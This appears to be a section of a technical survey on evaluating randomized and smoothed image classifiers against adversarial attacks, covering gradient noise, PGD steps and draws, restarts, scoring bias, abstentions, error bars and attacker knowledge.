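With r = 100, a single noise draw gives a direction about 84 degrees from the true one. The angle falls to 55 degrees with 50 draws, 41 degrees with 128 and 18 degrees with 1,000. The usual 10 to 30 draws give an alignment (the cosine of this angle) between 0.30 and 0.48. As a rule of thumb, m = r draws give an alignment of 0.71, and m = 10r draws give 0.95.

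An evaluator can estimate r without knowing the true gradient. Two independent batches of m draws have the same signal but independent errors, so the cosine c between their averages is about 1/(1 + r/m), and r is about m(1/c − 1). If two batches of 50 draws have a cosine of one third, r is about 100. The batches have to be separate because comparing each draw with an average that includes it makes the cosine too high. Even with ten draws of pure noise, it would be about 0.32.

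### What makes a single draw noisier

A higher noise level σ usually raises r. The 0.4/σ limit on the length of the true gradient drops from 1.6 at σ = 0.25 to 0.4 at σ = 1.0. If the true gradient shrank in proportion and the error of one draw kept its length, r would grow sixteenfold, so an attack with r = 100 at σ = 0.25 would have r = 1,600 at σ = 1.0. With 128 draws, its alignment would fall from 0.75 to 0.27, and it would need 2,048 draws to get back to 0.75.

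The real increase is probably smaller, because base networks trained on noisier images also have smoother gradients. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* shows smoother perturbations on ImageNet networks trained with more noise, even with one noise draw per attack step. Experiments in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* are still consistent with an increase. EOT attacks succeeded against defences with more randomness, but needed more iterations or larger perturbations.

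The number of draws needed also depends on the image. When the classifier is confident and correct, most noisy copies of the image have a true-label probability close to 1 and contribute almost no gradient. If only 5% of copies are close enough to the decision boundary to contribute much, a batch of ten draws contains none of them about 60% of the time, and normalisation then scales the small remaining gradient up to a full step. A batch of 128 contains about six such copies on average.

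An attack with a fixed number of noise draws m is therefore not equally strong against every classifier. If an evaluator uses 50 draws for both σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.0, the attack is probably weaker against the σ = 1.0 classifier, which may explain part of that classifier's measured robustness.

### The sweep on smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers

Salman and colleagues attacked Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers with 20 steps of PGD, varying the number of noise draws per step, m, from 1 to 128. With one draw, the attack was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base network f, which ignores the smoothing. More draws made the attack stronger, with no noticeable improvement beyond 128.

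A simple model of the path explains why one draw does so badly. T steps of length 2ε/T make a path 2ε long, so at an alignment of 0.10 the attack advances only 0.2ε in the useful direction. PGD on f follows the gradient of the wrong function, but that gradient is exact and changes little from step to step. Even if its alignment with the gradient of G were only 0.3, PGD on f would get three times as far.

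The same model may also explain why the gains stopped. At r = 100, for example, 128 draws move the image by 1.5ε, already more than the ball's radius, and 1,000 draws move it by 1.9ε. A more precise gradient therefore helps little, even though the 128-draw gradient is still 41 degrees off. The figure of 128 thus depends on the number and length of the steps as well as on the noise.

The result also depends on which classifiers were tested. For each perturbation budget, Salman and colleagues plotted the highest accuracy among classifiers with σ = 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, so the combined curve doesn't show whether the noisiest classifier needed more than 128 draws. The test also used images with 3,072 pixel values, and its result may not hold for ImageNet, where an image has about 150,000.

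### Draws against steps at the same cost

With fresh noise at each step, extra steps do some of the work of extra draws, because their errors partly cancel. Suppose the true gradient kept the same direction throughout. The useful motion would grow in proportion to T, while the sideways motion, being a random walk, would grow only with √T. The alignment of the total displacement would then be

1 / √(1 + r/(mT)),

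which depends only on mT, the total number of gradients. With r = 100, 20 steps of 128 draws and 2,560 steps of one draw would both end up with an alignment of 0.98.

The step length has to change too. Under the 2ε/T rule, 2,560 single-draw steps would move in almost the right direction overall but cover only a fifth of the distance to the surface of the ball. Steps ten times as long would reach the surface, and each would still be about a thirteenth as long as a step of the 20-step attack. An evaluator who raises T and shortens the steps in proportion may therefore see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the attack has converged.

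Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested trading noise draws for steps on defences that earlier researchers had broken with EOT. They cut the attacks to one draw per step and, in some cases, used more steps or a smaller step size.

| Defence | Steps × draws, original attack | Success | Steps × draws, without averaging | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
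| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 × 1 | 99.0% |
| Random rescaling | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 × 1 | 100% |
| Random pruning of activations | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 × 1 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activations | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 × 1 | 98.4% |
| Statistical detection test | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 × 1 | 96.1% |

Against random rescaling, an attack using 200 gradients worked as well as one using 30,000. Gao and colleagues conclude that most of these defences had too little randomness to need EOT. In terms of the formula, either r was small or the attack's many steps had already averaged out the noise.

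Randomized smoothing has more randomness, and averaging gradients over several noise draws made a difference here. Gao and colleagues used PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 to try to make Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers predict a particular wrong label. At σ = 0.25, PGD with one draw per step did well if it ran for enough steps. At σ = 0.5, PGD succeeded on 40.3% of images with 100 steps of ten draws each, and on 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one draw each. Both attacks computed 1,000 gradients.

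The simple model predicts a tie, but it assumes that the gradient's direction stays constant. In practice the direction changes as the attack alters the image, and errors from earlier steps can't cancel against later ones once the useful direction has changed. Step length may also have contributed. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* reports that single-draw attacks worked best with short steps and averaged attacks with longer ones. The shortest step in the test was 0.5/255, so even shorter steps might have narrowed the gap.

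All these attacks averaged the gradients of separate losses, so changing the number of noise draws, m, left their objective unchanged. Setting m = 1 can weaken an attack on the loss of the averaged probability more, because it also turns that attack into the weaker one on the average of the losses. Extra steps cancel random errors, but they don't reverse this change in the objective.

A graphics card with enough memory can process all the noise draws in a step at once, but the steps have to run one after another. An attack with 100 steps of ten draws each can therefore finish much sooner than one with 1,000 steps of one draw each.

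### More randomness, and a harder attack

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, studied a defence with far more randomness than cropping or rescaling. The defence applies a random series of changes, such as blurs, crops and colour shifts, to each copy of an image and averages the class probabilities over 20 copies. It classified 89.0% of unattacked images correctly on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They varied the numbers of attack steps and draws separately for several objectives, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, and measured the remaining accuracy.

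| Objective | 10 draws: 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps | 200 steps: 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the losses | 82.3% | 73.4% | 71.7% | 74.8% | 74.5% | 76.1% |
| Loss of the averaged probability | 82.4% | 71.1% | 65.1% | 73.8% | 70.7% | 68.5% |
| Margin between averaged scores | 80.7% | 66.1% | 58.3% | 70.7% | 66.6% | 62.5% |

The margin is the highest average score of any wrong class minus the average score of the true class. Two columns both use 200 steps and ten draws, and their results differ by up to 1.1 points, which roughly shows how much results vary between runs.

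With the average of the losses as the objective, accuracy stayed near 75% from 5 to 20 draws. An evaluator who tested only this objective might have mistaken that figure for the defence's real robustness. With the other two objectives, accuracy kept falling as draws increased. For the margin, doubling the draws from 10 to 20 lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, and quadrupling the steps from 200 to 800 lowered it by 7.9 points, or about 4 points per doubling. Extra draws and extra steps therefore lowered accuracy by roughly the same amount per gradient, as the simple model predicts.

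Sitawarin and colleagues explain such differences by the variance of the gradients, citing a convergence result for noisy gradient methods on smooth, convex problems. If v is the standard deviation of the gradient noise, the error after T steps is of order

1/T + v/√T.

Averaging m draws replaces v with v/√m, so the second term becomes v/√(mT), which depends on the total number of gradients, mT. The first term depends only on the number of steps, so extra draws can't fully make up for taking fewer steps. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so this result is only a guide.

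Across their attacks, lower variance went with lower accuracy, but variance can't be the whole explanation. In one test they used the same order of image transformations for all ten draws in a step. Accuracy under the average-of-losses attack fell from 70.8% to 51.4%, while the variance per pixel value fell only from 0.97 to 0.94. They measured the variance on the signs of the gradient, which are +1 or −1 and so have a mean square of 1. The squared signal therefore rose from about 0.03 to 0.06, and r fell from roughly 32 to 16. By the alignment formula, halving r has the same benefit as doubling the draws, yet doubling the draws had not helped with the same objective.

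Momentum is another way to average. The attacker follows a running sum of gradients in which older gradients count less. If the weights shrink by a factor μ per step and the true gradient changes slowly, momentum reduces the noise as much as multiplying the number of draws by (1 + μ)/(1 − μ). For μ = 0.9 this factor is 19, so ten draws per step would have the effect of 190, raising the alignment at r = 100 from 0.30 to 0.81 without computing extra gradients.

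Sitawarin and colleagues found that more momentum made the attack faster and stronger, but that the best value varied across settings. They chose AggMo, an optimiser that combines several momentum terms with different values of μ. Their final attack also used the margin objective and a technique that gives more weight to gradients passing through the network's skip connections. It reduced accuracy to 6.3%, compared with 70.8% for the standard EOT attack. Without momentum, accuracy stayed at 51%, and AggMo without the new objective reached 23%. Even the full attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy began to level off. They say that ten PGD steps are enough to get close to the best known attacks on networks without randomness.

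On CIFAR-10, the same standard attack overestimated robustness by only 4 points (33.8% against 29.9%), compared with 64 points on the other dataset.

AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, was weak even in its mode for randomized models. Sitawarin and colleagues ran it in that mode with 20 draws, and accuracy on Imagenette was still 88.6%, within half a point of the accuracy on unattacked images. They attribute this partly to AutoAttack stopping as soon as an image is misclassified. With a randomized classifier, that may happen on one unlucky draw, long before the attack has found a perturbation that works on most draws.

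### When averaging changes nothing

In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), Addepalli, Jain and colleagues add Gaussian noise to an inner layer of the network instead of to the image. They found that averaging gradients over several passes did not make PGD stronger, and that accuracy remained stable with 1,000 steps and with ten restarts.

One explanation is that r is close to zero. The training procedure penalises the network when its output with noise differs from its output without it, so different draws probably give similar gradients. If r were 0.1, a single draw would already have an alignment of 0.95. Averaging more draws could add almost nothing, so a small m would be enough.

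The same result would also appear if the gradient estimate were accurate but useless. More draws didn't help the average-of-losses attack on Imagenette, and that defence fell to 6.3% once the attack changed. An evaluator can tell a low r from a high one by comparing two independent batches of gradients. A cosine near 1 would confirm that noise isn't the problem, but the evaluator would still have to try other objectives or sources of gradients to check that the attack is strong.

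### A step sweep from 2026

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, evaluated a network of coupled oscillators, small units that influence one another's state over several rounds. The oscillators start from random states, so the network's predictions are random. It classified 86.8% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. The researchers attacked it with PGD using five draws per step and five restarts, and varied only the number of steps.

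| Attack | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, budget 8/255 | 79.80% | 77.90% | 76.51% | 76.10% |
| ℓ2, budget 0.5 | 82.32% | 82.28% | 82.26% | 82.11% |

Habibi and colleagues interpret the steady decrease as a sign that the gradients carry useful information. This is reasonable for the ℓ∞ attack, because a gradient of pure noise would be unlikely to find more adversarial examples with every increase in steps. The sweep also shows that ten steps were too few. Doubling the steps from 10 to 20 lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, while doubling them from 50 to 100 lowered it by 0.4, so with five draws per step the curve was nearly flat by 100 steps.

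A flat curve shows that more steps no longer help at that number of draws. It doesn't show what 50 draws would do, since m stayed at five throughout. AutoAttack's mode for randomized models, with 20 draws, gave a seemingly consistent 76.6%, but that mode performed very poorly against the defence that Sitawarin and colleagues tested.

In another experiment in the same paper, Habibi and colleagues made adversarial examples with 100-step PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on the oscillator network. Accuracy fell to 70.6% under the ℓ∞ budget and 78.5% under the ℓ2 budget, which is 5.5 and 3.6 points lower than under the direct attack, even though the examples used no gradients from the target. Under ℓ2, accuracy under the direct attack had changed by only 0.2 points between 10 and 100 steps, so the attack looked converged, but the transferred examples show that its accuracy estimate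 was too high.

As with Salman and colleagues' single-draw attack, an exact gradient from a different network worked better than the attack's estimated gradient from the target network. The attack may have used too few noise draws, but its objective may also have been unsuitable, or its gradient may have become unreliable after passing through the oscillators. A sweep over m would help distinguish these causes. Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further and do not treat their AutoAttack result as a worst case.

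### Raising the attack's strength until accuracy stops falling

The number of draws, the number of steps and the step length affect one another, so an evaluator has to vary them together as well as separately. The following is a workable procedure for one noise level.

1. Choose a fixed set of test images, the loss of the averaged probability as the objective, and a vote count n large enough that the vote adds little error. Keep all three the same throughout.
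2. Estimate r from two independent batches of gradients, both at the original images and at the end points of a trial attack. Start with m at least as large as a typical r, if the budget allows.
3. Double m with the number of steps fixed, trying several step lengths each time. A more accurate gradient may work better with longer steps.
4. Return to the starting m and double the number of steps, first with the step length unchanged and then with shorter steps. Keeping the length unchanged gives the attack a longer path.
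5. Double m and the number of steps together, again trying several step lengths. This can lower accuracy even when neither change did so alone, for instance if the better gradient needs more steps to reach a distant weak point.
6. Stop when a joint doubling no longer lowers accuracy by more than the measurement error, and report the whole grid of results.

Comparisons between attacks have less measurement error because every attack runs on the same images. If a stronger attack on 1,000 images turns 30 correct predictions into wrong ones and 10 wrong ones into correct ones, accuracy falls by 2 points, with a standard error of about 0.6 points. With two separate samples of 1,000 images and accuracies near 50%, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, too large to detect the drop reliably.

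Doubling both the steps and the draws quadruples the number of gradients. Starting from 20 steps and 128 draws, two such doublings give 80 steps and 512 draws, or 40,960 gradients per image. A few hundred images are often enough to find the settings, and the evaluator can then run the chosen attack on the full test set. The search has to be repeated for every noise level because r changes with σ. If accuracy levels off well above the certified accuracy, momentum, the margin objective and perturbations made on the base network are worth trying before the evaluator accepts the result.

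## Restarts and the scoring of random predictions

More draws and more steps improve a single run of PGD, but the run can still end at a point where the loss is only locally high. Evaluators therefore restart the attack from new random points in the ball and keep the worst outcome for each image. Moon, An and Song's PGD-10, for example, makes ten runs. Keeping the worst outcome is safe for a deterministic network, because a point it misclassifies once is misclassified every time.

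### What restarts find on a deterministic network

If one run breaks an image with probability q, then K independent runs break it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)^K.

If a single run succeeds with probability q = 0.2, at least one of ten independent runs succeeds 89% of the time. Restarts therefore help most on images where a single run succeeds only occasionally, and they add little where PGD nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

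Lucas and colleagues measured this by searching small slices of the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 with several methods. On an undefended network, one run of PGD found 92% of the images that any of the methods could break, and ten runs found all of them. They also tested a network with k-Winners-Take-All activations, which keep only the largest values in each layer and make the gradient less useful for finding attacks. On that network, PGD found 63% of the breakable images with one run, 86% with ten and 91% with twenty.

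Restarts can also reveal weaknesses that extra steps do not. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) reports 57.4% accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. An attack with 100 steps and no restarts lowered this only to 57.2%. An outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, combined 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and got 52.9%. Mosbach used only 1,000 test images, which gives the result a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the choice of images could explain part of the drop but probably not all of it.

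### Why the worst of ten predictions is biased

Each restart against a smoothed classifier ends with a prediction that uses new noise. A restart therefore adds both another search of the perturbation ball and another chance for the vote to return the wrong class.

Suppose there are two classes, f labels 60% of noisy copies correctly, and the defender classifies 50 copies and returns the more common label. The smoothed classifier g is correct on this image. The vote over 50 copies still goes wrong about 6% of the time, counting a tie as correct. Now let ten restarts end at ten points that are all no worse than the original image, with 60% of copies correct at each. The chance that at least one of the ten predictions is wrong is

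1 − (1 − 0.057)^10 ≈ 45%.

The evaluator would record a successful attack on nearly half of such images, even though the attack had found no adversarial example. With 1,000 copies per prediction, the chance of any wrong vote in ten predictions is below one in a billion.

The problem returns closer to the decision boundary, as the following probabilities of a wrong prediction show.

| Copies that f labels correctly | 50 copies, one prediction | 50 copies, any of ten | 1,000 copies, one prediction | 1,000 copies, any of ten |
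|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6% | 45% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 55% | 20% | 89% | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| 52% | 34% | 98% | 10% | 64% |

PGD pushes images towards the decision boundary, so when an attack narrowly fails, many of them end up in the bottom row. The number of votes that is enough for unattacked images may therefore be too small for attacked ones.

The worst-of-restarts rule is biased because it takes the minimum over restarts before the expectation. Let V_k be 1 if the prediction after restart k is correct and 0 otherwise. The evaluator wants the expected accuracy at the most damaging point found, min_k E[V_k]. The rule instead estimates E[min_k V_k], which is never larger and usually smaller. In the example with 50 copies, min_k E[V_k] is 94% and E[min_k V_k] is 55%.

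A single prediction per image also has sampling error, but the errors partly cancel because some images that g classifies correctly are scored as wrong and some that it misclassifies are scored as correct. Under the worst-of-restarts rule, a prediction that is correct by chance counts only if the other nine are also correct, so nearly all the error lowers the defence's measured accuracy.

Checking for success at every step increases the bias. Twenty steps and ten restarts give 200 predictions per image. Even if f labels 70% of noisy copies correctly throughout, there is about a 17% chance that at least one of the 200 votes, each over 50 copies, will be wrong.

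This error makes a defence look weaker, so it can hide the opposite error caused by a weak attack. Sitawarin and colleagues scored AutoAttack by counting an image as misclassified if the classifier got it wrong even once during the whole process. This rule strongly favoured the attacker, but the resulting accuracy was still higher than under their baseline EOT attack, so the rule had not made up for AutoAttack's weakness.

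Restarts can lower measured accuracy by finding new adversarial examples, or merely by giving a random prediction more chances to be wrong. Both effects follow the same formula, 1 − (1 − q)^K, so a curve of accuracy against the number of restarts can't distinguish them. An evaluator can distinguish them by scoring the end point of a single run ten times with fresh noise. If the worst of those ten predictions gives nearly the same accuracy as ten full restarts, the restarts found almost no new adversarial examples.

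### Three meanings of robust accuracy

Whether a single wrong prediction should count depends on the threat. Let p(δ) be the probability, over all the noise used in one complete prediction, that the prediction at x + δ is correct. Papers use at least three definitions of robust accuracy, each averaged over the test images.

*Expected accuracy* is the smallest value of p(δ) over the ball. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) correspondingly defines adversarial risk as the largest expected error that an adversary can cause by choosing a perturbation. This describes an attacker who submits a single perturbation once, without knowing the noise in advance.

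*Majority-vote accuracy* is the true robust accuracy of g, which the certificate bounds from below. It applies when the defender classifies so many noisy copies of each input that sampling error is negligible.

*Survival of N attempts* is the smallest value of p(δ)^N. It applies when an attacker can submit the same input N times and needs the classifier to err only once, such as someone trying to get a banned image past an upload filter.

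The definitions disagree widely at small vote counts. For an image on which f labels 60% of noisy copies correctly at the worst point in the ball, they give these scores:

| Definition | n = 1 | n = 50 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 60% | 94% | about 100% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Survival of 10 attempts | 0.6% | 55% | about 100% |
| Survival of 100 attempts | about 0% | 0.3% | about 100% |

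The perturbation that minimises p(δ) also minimises p(δ)^N, so an evaluator can use the same attack for both and change only the scoring. The worst-of-restarts rule resembles the survival definition with N = 10, but it sets N to the number of runs the evaluator had the compute for, which is unrelated to how many times a real attacker could try. If the threat model allows an attacker ten submissions, the evaluator should state this and use the defender's real vote count.

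Evaluations of language models have a similar problem. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often compare attack success rates that don't measure the same thing.

### The Nag Factor

Lucas and colleagues called the threat behind the survival definition the Nag Factor, after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker needs only the label returned by each attempt, not gradients or access to the network.

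One study compared ordinary randomized smoothing with its own fixed-seed version. For each CIFAR-10 test image, it classified 100,000 noisy copies, shuffled the results into groups of n and took the most common label in each group. This gave the probability p that a prediction is correct, and the probability p^N that all N attempts are correct. The fixed-seed version always gives the same answer for the same image, so its accuracy doesn't change with N.

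Randomized smoothing was less robust than the fixed-seed version at every n tested, including n = 100, and its accuracy kept falling as the number of attempts increased. The images had no adversarial perturbation, so the whole drop came from repeating the predictions. Worst-of-restarts scoring would produce the same drop with an attack that did nothing.

With n = 100, each image has 1,000 groups, too few to measure very small error rates. An image with no errors in 1,000 predictions could still have an error rate of 0.1%, in which case the chance of no errors in 1,000 attempts would be only 37%. So the true decline over many attempts could be steeper than measured.

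Fixing the seed doesn't improve the accuracy of a single prediction. In the example with 50 copies, about 94% of seeds give a classifier that is always right on the image, and the other 6% give one that is always wrong. Fixing the seed prevents an attacker from retrying with new noise, but it also gives the attacker a classifier that doesn't change between queries.

Abstention also offers some protection, because it limits PREDICT's probability of error to α per attempt. If g is right and α is 0.001, ten attempts produce a wrong label at most 1% of the time, but a thousand attempts could succeed up to 63% of the time. These limits apply only if an abstention doesn't count as a success for the attacker.

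### Choosing the perturbation and scoring it separately

Restarts are still useful against a smoothed classifier if the evaluator separates choosing a perturbation from scoring it. After the ten runs, the evaluator classifies noisy copies of each run's end point, keeps the end point whose copies are classified correctly least often, and scores it once with fresh noise.

The chosen end point must be scored again with fresh noise because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. Suppose all ten end points have a true share of 60% and the evaluator estimates each share from 50 copies. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 49% on average, which looks like a successful attack. Scoring the chosen point again brings the estimate back to about 60%. CERTIFY separates its samples for a similar reason. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class and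 another 100,000 to estimate its probability.

Using too few copies to choose the end point creates a smaller error in the other direction. Suppose one end point has a true share of correct labels of 45% and the other nine have 60%. With 50 copies per point, an evaluator picks the right one only about 70% of the time, and a wrong pick makes the measured accuracy too high. With 1,000 copies, the evaluator almost always picks the right one. The share of correct labels is also a better basis for the choice than the attack's loss, which was misleading when used to choose among restarts against randomized ensembles.

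Using many votes in the final scoring removes most of the remaining error for a modest amount of extra compute. Ten restarts of 20 steps with 128 draws take 25,600 forward and backward passes per image, while a final prediction from 10,000 copies takes only 10,000 forward passes. If the true share is 52%, that vote is wrong about 0.003% of the time.

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. For randomized defences, they run the evaluation five times and keep, for each image, the attack that does best on average over the five runs. They leave out FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, because it stops on or very near the decision boundary, where a slight change in the classifier can undo the result.

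Averaging each attack's predictions before picking the strongest attack reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the same five predictions are used to pick the attack and to score it. Suppose three attacks each leave a classifier 90% likely to be right on an image. Counting the image as wrong if any of the 15 predictions is wrong would give an average accuracy of 21%. Keeping the attack with the lowest average over five predictions would give about 79%, still 11 points too low. Scoring the chosen attack on five fresh predictions would give 90% on average.

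Addepalli and colleagues, whose defence adds noise to an inner layer, instead used a fixed set of noise vectors whenever they ran a series of attacks on the same image. They point out that even an unmodified image is likely to be rejected at least once if the classifier sees it often enough. With the noise fixed, ten restarts lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 54.61% to 54.57%, and CIFAR-100 accuracy from 29.16% to 29.01%. A deterministic network they also tested lost a similar amount, 0.00 and 0.17 points respectively.

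With fixed noise, the ten restarts largely share one sampling error. If the true share is 60% and each vote uses 100 copies, a vote is wrong about 1.7% of the time. Over ten restarts, the chance of at least one wrong vote rises to 16% with fresh noise but stays close to 1.7% with fixed noise as long as the end points are about equally damaging.

A drawback of fixing the noise vectors is that the result describes only that set, not g. If the attack also uses those vectors for its gradients, it may find a perturbation that works only with them. Lucas and colleagues add that the certificate no longer holds if the noise is fixed and the attacker knows it. An evaluator can measure the effect of the noise choice by repeating the evaluation with several independent sets and reporting the spread of the results.

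Fixing the noise also helps test the attack. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to confirm that an attack succeeds with one fixed random choice before restoring the randomness. If it fails even with the noise fixed, the attack is probably faulty.

### Counting abstentions

PREDICT can return the right label, return a wrong label, or abstain, so measuring accuracy requires a rule for abstentions. Salman and colleagues count them as errors. An evaluator could instead exclude them from the total, or count them as failed attacks if the attacker needs a wrong label. The three rules give different results on Cohen and colleagues' unattacked ImageNet images.

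| Vote count n | Abstention is an error | Abstention is left out | Only a wrong label is an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 74% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 71% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 70% | 70% |

Accuracy under the three rules differs by 12 points at n = 100 but by only one point at n = 10,000. As n grows, accuracy rises if abstentions count as errors and falls under the other two rules.

Salman and colleagues found the same rise under attack. They fixed the attack at 128 draws per step and varied only n, the number of copies PREDICT used. Accuracy rose with n because the classifier abstained less often. Their main results used n = 100,000. At α = 0.001, PREDICT needs only about 50.5% of the votes to return a label with that many copies, compared with 67% at n = 100.

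Counting abstentions as errors can push measured accuracy below the true robust accuracy of g, because g may be correct at a point where PREDICT abstains. The measured accuracy is then no longer an upper estimate. This matters at n = 100 but not at n = 100,000, where only a very narrow range of vote shares leads to abstention.

Some defences reject inputs on purpose. Addepalli and colleagues reject an image if the leading class gets too few of 100 votes, and they set the threshold so that the classifier rejects at most 10% of clean images that it would have labelled correctly. Under six attacks on CIFAR-10, 43.2% of images were accepted and correct every time, and 33.7% were accepted and wrong at least once. Their robust accuracy leaves out the rest:

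43.2 / (43.2 + 33.7) ≈ 56.2%.

If every rejection counted as an error, the figure would be 43.2%. Without any rejection, the same classifier scored 51.0%.

The formula does not separate rejections from accepted errors. When Addepalli and colleagues tested a detector called CCAT, every image was rejected under at least one attack, so no image was accepted and correct every time, and robust accuracy was 0%. Yet CCAT accepted a wrong label on only 8.5% of images. A user who can send rejected images to a person for review might prefer CCAT, but a self-driving car might have no time for that. They therefore also report the largest share of images that an attacker can get rejected, which was 47.4% for their own defence and 100% for CCAT.

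### Error bars over images and over noise

Two kinds of sampling affect the final figure. The evaluator tests a limited number of images, and each prediction uses a limited number of noisy copies. If the evaluator scores M randomly chosen images once each, with independent noise, and measures an accuracy A, the standard error is

√( A(1 − A) / M ).

For A = 50%, this gives a 95% interval of about ±4.4 points with 500 images, ±3.1 with 1,000 and ±1.0 with 10,000. The formula covers both kinds of sampling because each image contributes one random outcome, right or wrong. If all images share the same noise vectors, their errors are no longer independent and the interval may be too narrow.

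Scoring the same images several times isolates the variation that comes from noise, which is usually smaller than the variation from the choice of images. Suppose 5% of 500 images are so close to the decision boundary that their predictions are coin flips, and the predictions for the rest never change. Accuracy then has a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, while the standard error over images is 2.2 points. The standard deviation over five runs that Croce and Hein report for randomized defences therefore measures how repeatable the result is on those images, not how much it might vary on others.

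*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier warnings that small evaluations of language models give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. Evaluations of smoothed classifiers are prone to the same problem because certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image and certified only 500 images.

Certified accuracy needs a further correction, since CERTIFY can issue an invalid radius with probability up to α. Let Y be the number of images, out of M, that CERTIFY labels correctly with a large enough radius. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ρ over the noise, the true certified accuracy on those images is at least

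(1/(1 − α)) · ( Y/M − α − √( 2α(1 − α) log(1/ρ) / M ) − log(1/ρ)/(3M) ).

With 500 images, α = ρ = 0.001 and a measured certified accuracy of 49%, the bound is about 48%. The correction for noise lowers the accuracy by about one point, while the choice of 500 images leaves an uncertainty of more than four points either way.

None of these intervals accounts for the possibility that the attack is weak, so the true robust accuracy can be far below a measured 60% ± 1 percentage point on 10,000 images.

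## What the attacker knows about the noise

Attackers with the same perturbation budget around the same image can differ in what they know about the defender's noise. One may attack only the base classifier f and hope the result also fools the full defence. The white-box adversary knows how the defender draws noise and averages over similar draws of its own. The known-noise adversary has the defender's exact draws.

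| Attacker | Deployment | What the accuracy estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the base classifier only | The defender uses a public network, and the attacker doesn't know about the added noise | How well the defence resists ordinary adversarial examples |
| White-box | Code and weights are public, but every prediction uses fresh, secret noise | Expected accuracy at the most damaging single perturbation |
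| Known-noise | The code has a fixed seed, or the attacker can predict the random number generator | Robust accuracy of the deterministic classifier that those draws define |

Let V(δ, ω) be 1 if the defender classifies x + δ correctly with noise draws ω, and 0 otherwise. If δ_f is the perturbation that fools the base classifier, then

E[ min_δ V(δ, ω) ] ≤ min_δ E[ V(δ, ω) ] ≤ E[ V(δ_f, ω) ],

with expectations over ω. The known-noise adversary (left) can choose a different perturbation for every set of draws. The white-box adversary (middle) has to choose one perturbation for all of them.

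Suppose a defence makes one of two equally likely noise draws per prediction. On some image, one perturbation fools the classifier only under the first draw, and another only under the second. The known-noise adversary always succeeds, so accuracy on that image is 0%. The white-box adversary doesn't know the draw, so it succeeds half the time. Someone who attacks the base classifier might choose a third perturbation that fails under both draws.

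The inequality describes the best possible attacks, which PGD may not find. In Salman and colleagues' sweep, randomized PGD with one draw per step did worse than PGD on f, although it used more knowledge of the defence. Part of a measured gap between white-box and known-noise accuracy is therefore the real advantage of knowing the draws, which is 50 points in the example. The rest comes from the white-box attack's failure to find the best single perturbation, and a better attack would remove it.

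Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, call the known-noise setting less practical but say that it gives a reliable lower bound on accuracy. The left-hand side of the inequality is such a bound, but evaluators estimate it with PGD, and their estimate is too high if PGD misses perturbations that work.

### Attacks on the base classifier alone

Hoang and colleagues tested their own defence against two attackers who knew different amounts about it. The defence searches within a limited radius of each input for an image that a generative model reconstructs well from noisy copies, and classifies that image instead. The search uses a few noise draws with fixed seeds, so the result is deterministic. The first attacker knew only the classifier, and the second also knew the search procedure and the seeds. Both attacks used 20 PGD steps on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

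| Search radius | No attack | Classifier known | Classifier, search and seeds known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 87.88% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 86.73% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 84.17% | 69.08% |

Attacking the classifier alone ranks the three versions incorrectly. The version with the smallest radius looks best under that attack but is worst by 21 points under the other attack.

The budget and the number of steps are the same in both columns, but the comparison leaves out a white-box adversary, who would know the search procedure but not the seeds, so it can't show how much the seeds contributed. They probably contributed little, since Hoang and colleagues found that the randomness didn't affect how well the defence worked. The second attack also used BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which computes gradients as if the search returned its input unchanged. An exact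 gradient might lower the last column further.

They call the attack on the classifier alone a grey-box attack, although Moon and colleagues use that term for an adversary who doesn't know that someone modified the image beforehand.

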